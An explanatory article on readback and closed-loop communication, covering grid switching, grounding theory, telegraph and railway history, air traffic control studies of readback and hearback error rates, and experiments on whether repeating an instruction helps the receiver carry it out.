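# Closed-loop communication and readback as protection against misunderstood instructions

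## What is closed-loop communication, and which misunderstandings is it meant to catch?

In closed-loop communication, the receiver of an instruction repeats it back, and the requester checks the repetition before relying on it. Pilots and air traffic controllers work this way, as do many hospital teams, military units and power-grid operators. The practice is called readback in aviation, check-back in hospital training and "three-part communication" in the electricity industry. Some such check is needed whenever one party hands over a task and cannot watch the work, as people now do when they delegate tasks to AI agents (systems built on language models that act through software tools).

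An operator in a grid control room radios a technician at a substation: "Open breaker fifteen." A breaker is a large switch, and opening it cuts the current. The technician answers, "Open breaker fifty." "No," says the operator, "fifteen, one-five." This exchange contains all three steps of the loop. The operator (the requester) gives an instruction. The technician (the receiver) repeats it, which is the readback. The operator then compares the readback with what she meant, which is the hearback, and confirms or corrects it. After a correction the technician should read back again, since "fifteen" can be misheard a second time. If he had answered only "Roger", the operator would have known that he had received a message but not what he had heard.

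### From intention to action

An instruction can be wrong before anyone hears it. The operator wants breaker fifteen open but says "sixteen", perhaps because she has just been dealing with sixteen. The technician reads back "sixteen". This gives her a second chance to catch her slip, but only if she compares the readback with what she wanted rather than with what she remembers saying. If she chose the wrong breaker in the first place, an accurate readback will also match what she wanted, and the mistake will go unnoticed unless the technician knows better.

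*Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989), a study of how people in conversation check that they understand each other, distinguishes four states a listener can be in. The listener may not have noticed that anyone spoke, may have noticed without catching the words, may have heard the words correctly, or may have understood what the speaker meant by them. Closed-loop communication handles the first two well, because an operator who expects a readback treats silence as a fault, and a technician who caught only a crackle asks for a repeat. Mishearing is harder to catch, and it is the error readback is best suited to. A technician who mishears a number as "fifty" has no reason to doubt it, so only the operator can notice the mistake, and only if the technician says the number aloud.

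A listener can also hear every word and still misunderstand the message. In Clark and Schaefer's example, Ann tells Bob "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob might mishear this as "She's sleeping", think that Ann is talking about Diane, or think that Connie is leaving her husband. If Bob repeated what he heard word for word, Ann would discover the first mistake but not the other two.

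A readback cannot expose what goes wrong after the loop has closed. On the way to the switchyard, someone may stop the technician with a question, and he may then forget the instruction or remember it wrongly. He may also remember it but pull the neighbouring handle, or the breaker may jam. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) adds the case of someone who receives a command and ignores it. Even when a readback does expose an error, the requester still has to notice the discrepancy, and the correction has to change what the receiver does. Evidence that readbacks expose errors therefore does not yet show that they reduce wrong actions.

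Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* presents STAMP, an accident model based on systems theory. In STAMP, a controller sends commands to a process and relies on feedback to keep its picture of that process correct. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, therefore look for accidents in which the controller issues the right command but it never arrives or has no effect, and the controller assumes it worked because no feedback shows otherwise. A readback supplies part of the missing feedback. The operator learns from it what the technician heard, but she would need a position indicator on her panel to know whether the breaker had moved.

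### How much a reply shows

Clark and Schaefer argued that most theories of discourse oversimplify by assuming that whatever a speaker says becomes shared knowledge, either automatically or unless the listener shows signs of trouble. An operator who takes silence as confirmation makes the second assumption. On their account, the two parties need positive evidence of understanding, and they keep collecting it until both believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Clark and Schaefer call this process grounding. Clark and Brennan (1991) state in *Grounding in Communication* that a speaker cannot know whether she has succeeded unless her partner provides evidence of understanding.

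Clark and Schaefer list five types of evidence, "roughly from weakest to strongest". The first is continued attention, in which the listener keeps looking at the speaker. The second is starting on the relevant next contribution, such as answering the question. The third is acknowledgement ("uh huh" or a nod), and the fourth is demonstration, in which the listener shows what he has understood, for instance by paraphrasing it. The fifth is verbatim repetition, which they call display.

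That order needs changing for instructions. Traum, in *On Clark and Schaefer's Contribution Model and its applicability to Human-Computer Collaboration*, objects that there is little evidence for the ranking, and that a paraphrase is usually better evidence than a repetition because it shows some understanding as well as hearing. Suppose, for example, that the substation has a north yard and a south yard, each with its own breaker fifteen. The operator means the north one and wants the technician to wait for her word before starting work on the line.

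| Reply | What the technician says or does | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | "Roger." | He heard a transmission. | He may have heard "fifty". |
| Verbatim repetition | "Open breaker fifteen." | The words arrived intact. | He may be thinking of the south yard. |
| Paraphrase | "You want the north line dead." | He has the right line and the purpose. | He may intend to start work at once. |
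| Stated plan | "I'll open fifteen in the north yard, then start on the line." | The steps he intends, including one that the operator must stop. | He may forget the plan, depart from it or leave something out. |
| The action itself | He opens a breaker and a line goes dead. | What he did. | The evidence arrives after any damage. |

Clark and Schaefer drew on the London-Lund corpus, a collection of recorded British conversations, and one exchange in it supports Traum. One speaker asks who "evaluates" the property, and the other replies that the building society's surveyor does. The first speaker then explains that the question was about who decides the asking price. Repeating the question word for word would have sounded correct and left the misunderstanding hidden. The answer revealed it because its content depended on how the listener had interpreted the question, even though an answer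 is only the second-weakest kind of evidence on the original scale. Traum is right, however, that merely carrying on with the conversation proves little, since a listener who never registered the remark may do the same.

I would not rank verbatim repetition last for this reason, since the paraphrase in the table leaves out the number.

When the main risk is a mistaken digit or name, the requester needs to hear the exact words repeated. People seem to know this without training, as Clark and Schaefer note that a speaker who gives a telephone number can expect to hear it repeated verbatim. A paraphrase or a plan is a better check of whether the recipient has understood the purpose or the order of steps. When an order leaves the method to the subordinate, armed forces ask the subordinate to explain the plan, which is called a back-brief.

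Carrying out an instruction is good evidence that the listener understood it, but it comes too late to prevent a mistake. In another of Clark and Schaefer's examples, someone at dinner asks for the horseradish. Passing it shows understanding better than saying "Okay", and passing the mustard by mistake does no harm. With a breaker, however, the action that reveals a misunderstanding can also cause the accident that the readback should have prevented.

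The receiver might also mishear the confirmation, but Clark and Schaefer argue that the exchange can still end because each round needs weaker evidence than the one before. In one example from the corpus, a speaker gives a book's identification number, "F six two", the other repeats it, the first says "yes", and the second says "thanks very much" and moves on. Traum doubts that this settles the matter, since the required evidence must at some point fall to nothing, and he cites proofs that no number of acknowledgements can guarantee perfect mutual belief over a noisy channel. The last message in any exchange goes unconfirmed. In practice this matters little if the message is "yes", but it matters much more if it is a correction such as "no, one-five", which is why a correction calls for a second readback.

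The recordings are of casual conversation in and around British universities, taped without the speakers' knowledge, so they differ considerably from control-room talk. Clark and Schaefer expected talk about tasks to need stronger evidence, and one count they report fits the broader idea that the evidence people need depends on the situation. People followed an answer with a spoken sign of acceptance 36% of the time face to face and 50% of the time on the telephone, where the other person can't see a nod.

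### Repeated telegrams and train orders

Telegraph companies sold this check as an extra long before psychologists studied it. On its 1887 message form, Western Union advised customers to have a message "repeated", which meant that the receiving end telegraphed it back to the originating office for comparison. This added half the regular rate to the price. The company accepted liability for up to fifty times the price of sending a repeated message, but only up to the sending price for an unrepeated one.

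*Primrose v. Western Union Telegraph Company*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1894, concerned a $1.15 telegram sent without repetition, which would have added about 58 cents. Frank Primrose, a wool dealer in Philadelphia, had sent an agent west with instructions to buy 50,000 pounds of wool and then await orders. He wired the agent in a private code in which "bay" stood for "I have bought". A relay operator in Kansas had "bay" on his copy, but the next operator wrote "buy", which differed by a single dot in the telegraph code of the day. The agent bought about 300,000 pounds, and Primrose lost more than $20,000.

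His lawyers argued that a company paid to send a message should do whatever correct transmission requires, including repeating the message, without charging the customer for protection against the company's own negligence. The Court upheld the company's terms and limited the damages to the price of the message. Repetition would have checked only the letters, because the company's clerks would have compared the two texts and nobody would have asked the agent what he took the message to mean.

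On single-track railways, where a wrong word could send two trains into each other, repetition became part of the procedure. Anderson's *The Train Wire* (second edition, 1891) describes the steps. The station operator sets a signal to stop the train, writes down the dispatcher's order and immediately repeats it word for word. In the dispatcher's office, a second operator checks each word as it comes back, on some railways underlining it, and then wires "O K", which each station acknowledges. When the train arrives, someone reads the order aloud while the crew follow on their own copies. The crew sign, and the operator wires their signatures to the dispatcher. The crew receive the order only after the dispatcher replies "complete".

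Anderson also worked out what should happen if the wire failed partway through the exchange. If it fails before a station has acknowledged the "O K", the order has no force and the train may run by the timetable. If it fails afterwards, the train must wait, because the opposing train may already be acting on the same order.

A correct readback can miss an error in the written copy. In one incident in the book, an operator heard the name of a meeting place correctly, wrote down a different one, and repeated the correct name to the dispatcher. The crew would have acted on the written name. Anderson therefore insisted that operators read back from the sheet the crew would receive, and that each check his own copy while the other stations repeated theirs.

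The railways had also tried something closer to paraphrase. In the early days the dispatcher added "how do you understand?" to an order, and the trainmen had to write out their understanding in reply. A paraphrase is better evidence of understanding than repetition only if the receiver composes it. Anderson suspected that most of the trainmen copied the order verbatim, and he reports that some let the operator write the reply for them. He preferred exact repetition of orders in a few fixed forms whose meaning every crew already knew.

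Electric grid operators in North America have more freedom in wording. NERC's reliability standard *COM-002-4* requires the receiver of a spoken operating instruction to repeat it, "not necessarily verbatim", or ask to hear it again. The issuer must confirm a correct repetition, reissue the instruction after a wrong one, or take some other action if no response comes. The U.S. regulator, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, approved the standard in *Communications Reliability Standards* (2015).

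## How does readback work in air traffic control, and how often does it fail?

An air traffic controller speaks to many crews over one radio frequency, and each crew repeats its own instructions back. A typical instruction is "American Ten turn left heading two one zero." "American Ten" is the call sign, so everyone on the frequency knows which crew the instruction is for. The rest gives the direction of the turn and the new compass heading, 210 degrees. The pilot repeats all of it, including the call sign.

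According to *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2006), private pilots sometimes jot the instruction on a pad, while airline pilots often dial the new heading, altitude or speed into the autopilot panel as they receive it. By the time airline pilots read back a wrong value, they may already have set it. The controller has little time to catch the error. In the study's recordings from five busy American facilities, a controller transmitted about once every 13 seconds on average.

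### What crews must say back

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, sets the worldwide standard for readback. Crews must read back route clearances and any instruction to enter, cross, land on, take off from or hold short of (stop before) a runway. They must also read back the runway in use, altitudes, headings, speeds, transponder codes and altimeter settings, which adjust the altimeter for local air pressure. They may acknowledge other instructions without repeating them, as long as the reply makes clear that they have understood and will comply. The controller must listen to the readback and correct any discrepancy at once.

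American rules require less of the pilot. *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009) reports that the pilots' manual only suggests reading back the numbers in altitude and heading instructions, while the controllers' handbook requires controllers to verify any readback they receive. The handbook's 2015 edition also requires controllers to ensure that hold-short instructions are read back. By custom, controllers accept an incomplete radio frequency in a readback, because every frequency in the band begins with the same digit. In 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on the runway at Tenerife after one crew began its take-off without clearance. The collision killed 583 people and pushed aviation authorities towards stricter phraseology.

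How often pilots read back instructions in full has varied considerably with the type of control. En route centers handle aircraft cruising between airports, approach controls handle arrivals and departures, and towers handle the runways. In an analysis of recordings from American en route centers published in 1993, pilots read back 71% of clearances in full and answered 6% with only "roger" or a similar acknowledgment. At towers a year later, they read back 28% of messages in full and 37% in part, acknowledged 27% without repeating anything, and answered 7% by clicking the microphone switch. By 2003–04, pilots at the five busy approach controls were reading back 83% in full, compared with 60% in a similar analysis from 1996.

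A "roger" saves a second or two on a crowded frequency, and the first two of these studies accept that it is often necessary in very busy periods. But it can also waste time. One pilot on the en route tapes answered "roger" to a frequency change and then had to call back to ask for the frequency.

### What a controller can miss

Controllers can fail at hearback in two ways, the more familiar of which is overlooking a wrong readback. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) describes a controller who told a crew to descend to 17,000 feet, gave them an altimeter setting of 2997 and asked for a speed of 200 knots. The pilot read back the right altitude, but a speed of 300 knots and an altimeter setting of 2977. The controller corrected the altimeter setting, which was the last thing he had heard, and missed the speed.

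The other, a Type II hearback error, is to miss one's own mistake when the pilot repeats it accurately, as the grid operator might after saying "sixteen" for breaker fifteen. *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) describes a similar error. A controller told flight 1471 of one airline to change frequency when he meant flight 1471 of another. The pilot he had meant replied "1471, good day", leaving out the airline's name, the only word that would have exposed the mistake. This caused no harm, because only one of the two call signs was in use on the frequency and the controller knew the pilot's voice.

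The tape studies measure only overlooked readback errors. Their analysts compared each readback with what the controller had said. A recording doesn't show what the controller meant to say, so none of the rates below include Type II errors. It also doesn't show what the controller noticed. A controller who says nothing after a wrong readback may have missed the error, or may have heard it and judged that it did not matter. "Uncorrected" is therefore more accurate than "missed" for these cases, although most of the literature uses the two interchangeably.

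### Counting errors on tape

Cardosi's en route study used 47 hours of tape from eight centers, about half from periods of high workload and half from periods of moderate workload. A former controller and three pilots listened to the tapes and transcribed the errors. They found 27 communication errors among 3,576 clearances, and the study treats these as readback errors. Controllers failed to correct three of them. In one of the three, a pilot cleared down to 12,000 feet read back "two thousand", and the controller then gave the local altimeter setting.

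Her tower study used the same approach on 48 hours of tape from ten airports. It found 19 readback errors in 8,444 messages, or about one in 440, and controllers did not correct seven of them. Both reports also cite an analysis by Morrow, Lee and Rodvold of 42 hours of approach control, in which fewer than 1% of readbacks were wrong and controllers corrected only half of the errors.

| Study | Type of control | Recordings | Readback errors | Uncorrected |
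|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardosi, 1993 | En route | 47 hours, 8 centers | 27 in 3,576 clearances | 3 of 27 (11%) |
| Morrow, Lee and Rodvold, 1993 | Approach | 42 hours | Under 1% | About half |
| Cardosi, 1994 | Tower | 48 hours, 10 towers | 19 in 8,444 messages | 7 of 19 (37%) |
| Prinzo and colleagues, 2006 | Approach | 52 hours, 5 facilities | 723 in 11,159 messages | 665 of 723 (92%) |

The three older studies agree that wrong readbacks are rare, but they provide much less evidence about how often controllers catch them. En route controllers left three of 27 errors uncorrected and tower controllers seven of 19, which are compatible with true rates of about 2% to 29% and 16% to 62% respectively (95% confidence intervals). The ranges overlap, so the tapes do not establish that tower controllers miss a larger share of wrong readbacks. Cardosi says that there were too few errors in either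 study to add to the understanding of hearback.

The method may also overstate the share of readback errors that controllers correct. A corrected error is easy to find on a tape because a second exchange follows it. Without that cue, an error sounds like any other readback, and the analyst may miss it because he too tends to hear what he expects. The count also depends on the analysts' judgement. In the tower study, a pilot who had just landed on runway 29 Right and had to cross 29 Left read back that he would cross 29 Right. Nobody corrected him, but the analysts considered it a slip of the tongue and left it out of the error count.

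### Where the 92% comes from

The figures in the last row of the table look very different from those in the other rows. They have circulated through *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017), a seminar paper from the MITRE Corporation, which does research for the US aviation authority. The paper gives a readback error rate of 6% for approach control, with 92% of the errors going uncorrected, and cites a 2009 report. That report covers en route control and gives a different error rate. The 6% and the 92% come from a 2006 report on approach control by the team that wrote the 2009 report.

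For that report, Prinzo and colleagues asked the five busiest approach control facilities in the contiguous United States for recordings of their peak periods between October 2003 and February 2004. They used verbatim transcripts to score the pilot's reply to each of 11,159 messages. They found 723 errors in 688 of the replies (6.2%). Controllers corrected 58 of the errors and did not correct the other 665.

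Almost two thirds of the 723 errors were omissions. If the controller said "turn left heading two one zero" and the pilot answered "two one zero", the missing word "heading" counted as an error. The answer "two hundred and ten degrees" also counted, as a substitution of words. A controller could reasonably let either pass. Other omissions left out important information, such as when pilots said "eighty knots" for 180 or agreed to keep a speed without naming the point up to which it applied. A more lenient scoring, reported in a footnote, accepted shortened numbers and some missing words, which lowered the error rate from 6.2% to 1.3%.

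A 2009 report by Prinzo and colleagues shows even more clearly how much the error rate depends on what counts as an error. They analyzed 51 hours of en route recordings from 2006 and counted omissions separately. Of 3,799 readbacks, 71% departed in some way from the controller's full wording, but only 4% contained a substitution or transposition, such as "flight level two four zero" for "two three zero". Nearly all the omissions involved a dropped word like the "point" in a radio frequency.

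Wrong numbers are the errors that matter most in judging whether readback exposes misunderstandings. The 2006 report lists 128 cases in which the pilot substituted one or more digits, or 1.1% of the messages. That is close to the 0.8% Cardosi found en route, so most of the gap between 6% and under 1% comes from differences in how errors were counted.

It accounts for less of the 92%. Controllers corrected 38 of the 128 wrong numbers and left the other 70% uncorrected, a far larger share than in either of Cardosi's studies. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Prinzo and colleagues report for each type of instruction.

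| Wrong number in | Readbacks | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Radio frequency | 42 | 17 |
| Heading | 32 | 6 |
| Speed | 21 | 5 |
| Altitude | 13 | 4 |
| Altitude restriction | 10 | 2 |
| Route or position | 9 | 4 |
| Altimeter setting | 1 | 0 |

The team's second report suggests that controllers may save corrections for readbacks that could affect safety, aircraft performance or the flow of traffic. That fits the omissions very well, since controllers corrected only 8 of 461. It fits the heading errors reasonably well, because a wrong turn soon shows on the radar display. It fits the altitude errors less well, because altitude is one of the main things that keep aircraft apart, yet controllers let nine of 13 pass without comment. Some controllers probably did not hear the error. Workload may explain part of the difference from Cardosi's results, since these recordings came only from peak periods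 at the busiest facilities in the country, whereas half of Cardosi's tapes came from quieter hours. The use of transcripts may explain another part, since an analyst comparing lines of text will find uncorrected errors that an analyst listening to a tape would miss.

Pilots say a wrong number in roughly one readback in a hundred. Studies estimate that controllers fail to correct between about a tenth and more than two thirds of wrong readbacks, and the highest estimate comes from the study with the most errors.

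### Long messages and expected ones

Controllers on a crowded frequency are tempted to combine several instructions in one transmission to reduce the number of calls. The pilot then has to remember all of them until the controller stops talking. Prinzo and colleagues cite laboratory work in which sounds held in verbal memory begin to fade after about two seconds unless the listener rehearses them. In a long instruction, the next item arrives before the pilot can rehearse the previous one.

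On the en route tapes, pilots made errors more often when clearances were longer. Cardosi measured length in "elements", each a new piece of information the pilot had to remember. The error rate was 0.4% for clearances with one element, 0.7% with three and 1.4% with four. Clearances with five or more made up about 4% of the total but accounted for 26% of the errors. Cardosi recommended including no more than four pieces of information in an unexpected transmission. The doubling between three and four elements is weak evidence because there were only three errors at each length, but the rise at five and above is easier to believe. The 2006 report found the same pattern in approach control using a much broader definition of error. Pilots gave faulty readbacks to 3.8% of messages covering one topic and 25.7% of those covering four.

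At the towers, message length made little difference. Pilots read back 80% of the messages with nine or more elements, and none of those readbacks contained an error. Cardosi's explanation is that much of what tower controllers say is predictable. A pilot who knows the airport has a good idea of the taxi route before the controller gives it, and can treat a string of taxiways as one familiar item.

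Expectation can also produce errors. One tower controller told a crew on final approach "change runway, one six left, cleared to land", and the pilot read back a clearance to land on one six right, the runway he had been expecting. Five of the 19 tower errors involved mixing up left and right runways with the same number. Expectation can also make controllers miss readback errors. They expect to hear the instruction they have just given, and by the time the pilot replies they may already be thinking about the next aircraft. Cardosi concludes that nobody can realistically expect controllers to catch every error while doing their other work.

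She concludes from this that pilots who are unsure what they heard should ask for a repeat, a lesson that applies to any readback. Some pilots instead read back their best guess and rely on the controller to correct it. A guess sounds just like a confident readback, so the controller doesn't know to listen more closely, and if he misses the error, the pilot takes his silence for confirmation. Asking is safer, though it adds more talk on the frequency. On the en route tapes, pilots asked for a full or partial repeat 51 times, nearly twice as often as they made a readback error, and she regards each request as preventing both a readback error and a hearback error.

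### The right instruction to the wrong aircraft

The controller can also learn from a readback who took the instruction, if it includes the call sign. Pilots gave their complete call sign in only 58% of the erroneous readbacks on the en route tapes, and gave no call sign in 27%.

In 29 cases on those tapes, the pilot answered with a different call sign from the one the controller had used, and the two resolved only 39% of these mismatches. One pilot told the controller that his flight was 362, but the controller called it 360 and was still doing so when he later cleared it for an approach. The pilot kept replying as 362. On the tower tapes, pilots and controllers resolved slightly fewer than half of 81 such mismatches, usually because the controller adopted the pilot's version without comment.

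Almost all of these were harmless, because the controller could see the aircraft on radar or through the window and recognized the pilot's voice. Occasionally the crew of another aircraft accepted the instruction. At one tower, flights 218 and 1018 of the same airline were approaching the same runway, and the crew farther out accepted a landing clearance meant for the flight ahead, which landed without incident. The approach recordings of 2003–04 contain four such cases in 52 hours. The controllers caught two immediately. In another, a crew accepted a frequency change meant for a different flight of the same airline and left the channel before the controller could call them back.

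### From a wrong readback to a wrong action

In one exchange on the tower tapes, the controller told a departing crew to turn right to heading 135 and cleared them for take-off on runway 12. The pilot read back the take-off clearance with a heading of 120, apparently confusing the heading with the runway number. The readback revealed the mistake, but the controller did not correct it. The aircraft made the wrong turn, and the controller later had to correct its course. Cardosi thinks the unusual order of the message, with the heading before the runway, may have contributed to both the pilot's error and the controller's.

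Such cases are rare in the tape studies partly because of the studies' method. The analysts listened to one frequency for an hour at a time and did not follow flights from one controller to the next, so they would have missed a mistake discovered later. They also could not compare flights that used readback with similar flights that did not. The studies measure how often the first two steps occurred, errors being exposed and errors being corrected, but provide very little information about the third.

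*Pilot-Controller Communication Errors* (Cardosi, Falzarano and Han, 1998) used incident reports that American pilots and controllers voluntarily sent to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Such reports contain far more errors than 50 hours of tape, and the people involved can explain how a mistake came about. Researchers can't calculate an error rate from them, because nobody reports the readbacks that went well or the mistakes that no one noticed. A European study of incidents from 2004, which Chen and colleagues summarize, found that readback and hearback errors were the most common communication problem between pilots and controllers.

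Chen and colleagues also estimate how often uncorrected readback errors lead to runway incursions, an accident precursor in which an aircraft is on a runway without authorization. An earlier MITRE analysis sampled incursions that investigators had attributed to controllers and found readback errors behind 10.7% of them, which it scaled up to 129 incursions over six years. To estimate the number of uncorrected readback errors in the same period, Chen and colleagues assume one readback error per hour on each frequency, two frequencies at each of about 500 towers, and controllers who miss 40% of the errors. The result is one incursion for every 163,000 uncorrected readback errors.

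That figure probably understates the risk. It assumes that every tower produces errors at the same rate around the clock. Cardosi's tower tapes, which came from moderately busy and very busy periods, contain 0.4 errors an hour, less than half the assumed rate. With her figures for both errors and misses, the ratio becomes about one incursion in 60,000. The risk per error is still tiny, but the ratio excludes altitude deviations and everything else that can go wrong away from a runway.

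Few uncorrected readback errors end badly, for several reasons. The pilot may have heard correctly and misspoken, in which case he will still do the right thing. Many instructions also leave room for small errors, and flying ten knots too fast for a minute seldom matters. Most importantly, the controller keeps watching the aircraft and can step in when it departs from what he wanted, as happened with the crew that turned to 120. This monitoring makes it hard to tell how much readback itself contributes to safety. It is also unavailable to a requester who can't see the work being done.

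### Software that listens to readbacks

If controllers miss readback errors because they are busy and expect to hear the right answer, a computer might catch more of them. In the design Chen and colleagues describe, speech recognition turns both sides of the conversation into text. The software uses the call sign to match each instruction with its readback, then compares their meanings. If they differ, the software waits briefly before alerting the controller, who may already be correcting the error. Retired controllers who advised on the display rejected a proposal to suggest wording for the correction because they felt it took too much of the decision away from the controller.

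Comparing readbacks with instructions by software is difficult because a readback can differ from the instruction and still be acceptable. The team studied 150 exchanges between pilots and ground controllers at John F. Kennedy airport in New York. In one, the controller gave a runway and told the crew to taxi right on taxiway Alfa and stop before Juliet. The pilot read the items back in a different order and left out the right turn. The controller did not correct this, possibly because the right turn was the obvious route. Software that required the turn to be read back would have raised a false alarm.

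The team then tested a simple rule on hold-short instructions. The pilot had to repeat both the instruction to hold short and the name of the runway. Of 220 readbacks, 21 broke the rule, and the software detected 19 of them. It also raised false alarms on 18 of the 199 that followed it, because it failed to recognize part or all of what the pilot said. Pilots' speech is harder for the software to recognize than controllers' because pilots speak more tersely and their transmissions are noisier.

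Catching 19 out of 21 seems better than controllers did in the tape studies, except perhaps those en route, but the test set was unusual because the rule classed almost 10% of the readbacks as faulty. According to the paper, that rate alone would produce too many alerts for a working tower. In five of the nine cases where the pilot left out both the instruction and the runway, the controller had already dealt with the omission. Requiring only one of the two items would have removed 12 of the 21 alerts.

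The false alarms are a bigger problem when real errors are rarer. Suppose that one readback in a hundred is wrong, as the tape studies suggest, and that the software performs as it did in this test. Out of 10,000 readbacks, it would catch about 90 of the 100 errors and raise about 900 false alarms, so about one alert in eleven would point to a real error. People soon learn to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong. For half the alerts to be real errors, the software would have to cut its false alarms from 9% of good readbacks to less than 1%.

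Speech recognition has improved greatly since 2017, and the team's first trials with neural networks on the same training data already improved recognition of both controllers and pilots. Better recognition removes the alarms caused by mishearing the pilot, but it doesn't determine which differences between an instruction and its readback matter. To judge that, the software needs the information the controller has, such as whether the crew has only one sensible way to turn and what the consequences of leaving the difference uncorrected would be.

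### Text in place of speech

Controllers can also send some instructions as text over a data link. The message appears on a cockpit screen, and the crew answers by pressing a key, usually "wilco" (short for "will comply") or "unable". International rules do not normally require the crew to read a text instruction back by voice.

Sending instructions as text prevents many of the errors that readback is meant to catch. The pilot can't mishear a digit and can reread a long route instead of memorizing it. Another crew with a similar-sounding call sign can't accept the message by mistake. In 2017, Chen and colleagues wrote that speech was still the primary means of control, and they expected text to supplement radio rather than replace it in the near term.

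"Wilco" commits the pilot to more than "roger" does, but it is equally weak evidence that the pilot understood the instruction, because it repeats none of it. It shows the controller only that someone pressed the key. A pilot who misreads 12,000 as 10,000, or reads it correctly but dials in the wrong value, sends the same reply as one who makes no mistake, and the controller finds out only when the aircraft moves. A spoken readback at least gives the controller a chance to catch the misreading.

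There is even less protection against Type II errors. Cardosi pointed out in 1994 that data link would eliminate many call sign confusions but would not prevent a controller from sending an instruction to the wrong aircraft. If the controller picks the wrong flight from a list or types the wrong altitude, the message arrives as sent. The crew has no reason to doubt it and replies "wilco", which doesn't repeat the instruction, so the controller has no readback in which to notice the mistake.

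## Does repeating an instruction help the receiver carry it out?

People often repeat a telephone number aloud to remember it until they can write it down. Readback might help receivers remember an instruction in the same way, which would make it useful even when the requester isn't listening. Laboratory experiments can show whether this happens, unlike recordings of radio traffic.

Psychologists have some reason to expect a benefit, because people learn material better when they have to retrieve it from memory, which researchers call the testing effect. In *Retrieval enhances route knowledge acquisition, but only when movement errors are prevented*, Kelly, Carpenter and Sjolund ran five experiments on whether the effect extends to learning a route. It did so only when people were kept from making wrong movements, which suggests that practising from memory is less useful when people practise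 their mistakes. People also learn a route for later use, whereas a pilot told to turn to heading 210 needs the number for only a few seconds.

### Commands on a grid

In *Comprehension of Navigation Directions*, a report to NASA, Healy and Schneider (2000) describe an experiment they ran with Immanuel Barshi of NASA's Ames Research Center. Forty-eight college students followed directions modelled on those of air traffic control. The screen showed four stacked four-by-four grids, which represented the levels of a three-dimensional space. Each message contained one to six commands, such as "turn left two squares" or "climb down one level", and the student had to click the right squares in the right order. One wrong click made the whole message count as an error.

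Half of the students heard the messages and half read them. Within each group, half repeated each message aloud before they started clicking. Each student received 72 messages, some with four words per command and some with two ("left two"). Nobody corrected a wrong repetition, so any benefit had to come from the act of repeating.

Students who repeated the messages followed them less accurately on average than those who did not. When students heard the messages, repeating them made no difference for up to three commands but lowered accuracy for four or more. When they read the messages, repeating them lowered accuracy at every length. Accuracy fell most for long messages in the wordier form.

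Accuracy fell with each added command, most sharply between three and four, but doubling the words in each command had little overall effect. "Left two" and "turn left two squares" describe the same movement, so the students were probably remembering movements rather than words, and many could hold only about three. Pilots on the en route tapes also made more errors with longer clearances.

Repeating commands did the most harm where it required the most speech. Six commands take 24 words to repeat in the longer form and 12 in the shorter. Healy and Schneider therefore attribute the harm to interference from speaking. In their account, saying the commands aloud disturbs the memory that students need to carry them out. Written messages add the work of turning print into speech.

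*Common Modality Effects in Immediate Free Recall and Immediate Serial Recall* describes a similar loss in memory for lists. People who read each item aloud as it appeared remembered the end of the list about as well as people who heard it, but they remembered the earlier items less well than people who heard the list or read it silently. The researchers suggested that speaking limited their rehearsal of the earlier items.

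Delay may explain part of the loss on the grid. A student who must say 24 words before clicking has to remember the first command for several seconds longer than one who can start immediately. The experiment can't easily separate the effect of this delay from the effect of speaking, because a longer repetition increases both, as it would for anyone who reads back an instruction before acting.

The full article, *Effects of instruction modality and readback on accuracy in following navigation commands* (Schneider, Healy and Barshi, 2004), followed four years later. It reports three experiments in which participants repeated the whole message, a reduced form of it or nothing. As before, repetition generally lowered accuracy on longer messages, especially written ones.

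The evidence that repeating an instruction can hurt is stronger than the evidence about why, partly because the reduced form gave mixed results. If the amount of speech did the damage, people who said less should have followed the instructions better. They did with written messages, which the researchers attributed to better scanning of the text, but with heard messages the reduced form gave no advantage over full repetition. Perhaps choosing which words to leave out took as much effort as saying them.

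### One step at a time

Repetition may do less harm when the receiver repeats each step as it arrives. In *Following instructions from working memory*, Jaroslawska, Gathercole and colleagues (2016) gave 52 children, aged seven to nine, sequences such as "Touch the red ruler and then pick up the yellow folder". The sequences grew to as many as six actions. The children sometimes only listened, sometimes repeated each step aloud before hearing the next, and sometimes performed each step as they heard it. Afterwards they either recited the whole sequence or carried it out.

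Repeating the steps made no detectable difference compared with listening, whether the children then recited the sequence or performed it. Performing each step during the instruction clearly helped them recite the sequence later, so the recitation test could detect a benefit. It did not clearly help them perform the sequence, so the evidence that repetition doesn't help performance is weaker.

The children remembered more of a sequence when they performed it than when they recited it. *Benefit of enactment over oral repetition of verbal instruction* (Yang, Gathercole and Allen, 2013) reports the same advantage in adults. This may partly explain why pilots who misspeak in a readback can still carry out the instruction correctly.

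### Pilots and repeated numbers

Airline pilots have much more practice at repeating instructions than students or children. In *Say Again?* (1995), Bürki-Cohen played recorded clearances to 24 airline pilots, who read each one back and set the values on a mock autopilot panel. The clearances contained three to five pieces of information and followed no coherent flight plan, so the pilots could not guess what was coming. They also had no notepads, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Studies Investigate the Role of Memory In the Interaction Between Pilots* (1998). Errors generally rose with the number of items, but the overall rate did not exceed 4.2% for any combination of length and number format.

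The pilots' error rate may be higher when counted by whole clearance. Their highest rate occurred with five items. If that rate applies to each item, and errors on different items are independent, about one in five of those clearances would contain a mistake. The student experiment scored whole messages, so its results can't be compared directly with the pilots' 4.2%.

All the pilots had to read back, so the experiment can't show whether doing so helped them. They could speak and set the panel in either order, which suggests they might avoid the students' difficulty by entering a value before speaking could disturb their memory of it. In 42 instances a pilot set the correct number and left out the required readback altogether. Those pilots evidently did not need to say the number aloud to remember it.

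Repetition by the requester looks more promising. In some of Bürki-Cohen's clearances, the controller gave a number in two forms, as in "one six thousand, that's sixteen thousand". Errors on these restated numbers did not rise as the clearances grew longer. In *Which modality is best for presenting navigation instructions?* (2013), Fierman, Buck-Gengler and colleagues had students follow directions through a similar on-screen space. They found that repetition and practice mattered much more than whether students heard, read or saw the instructions.

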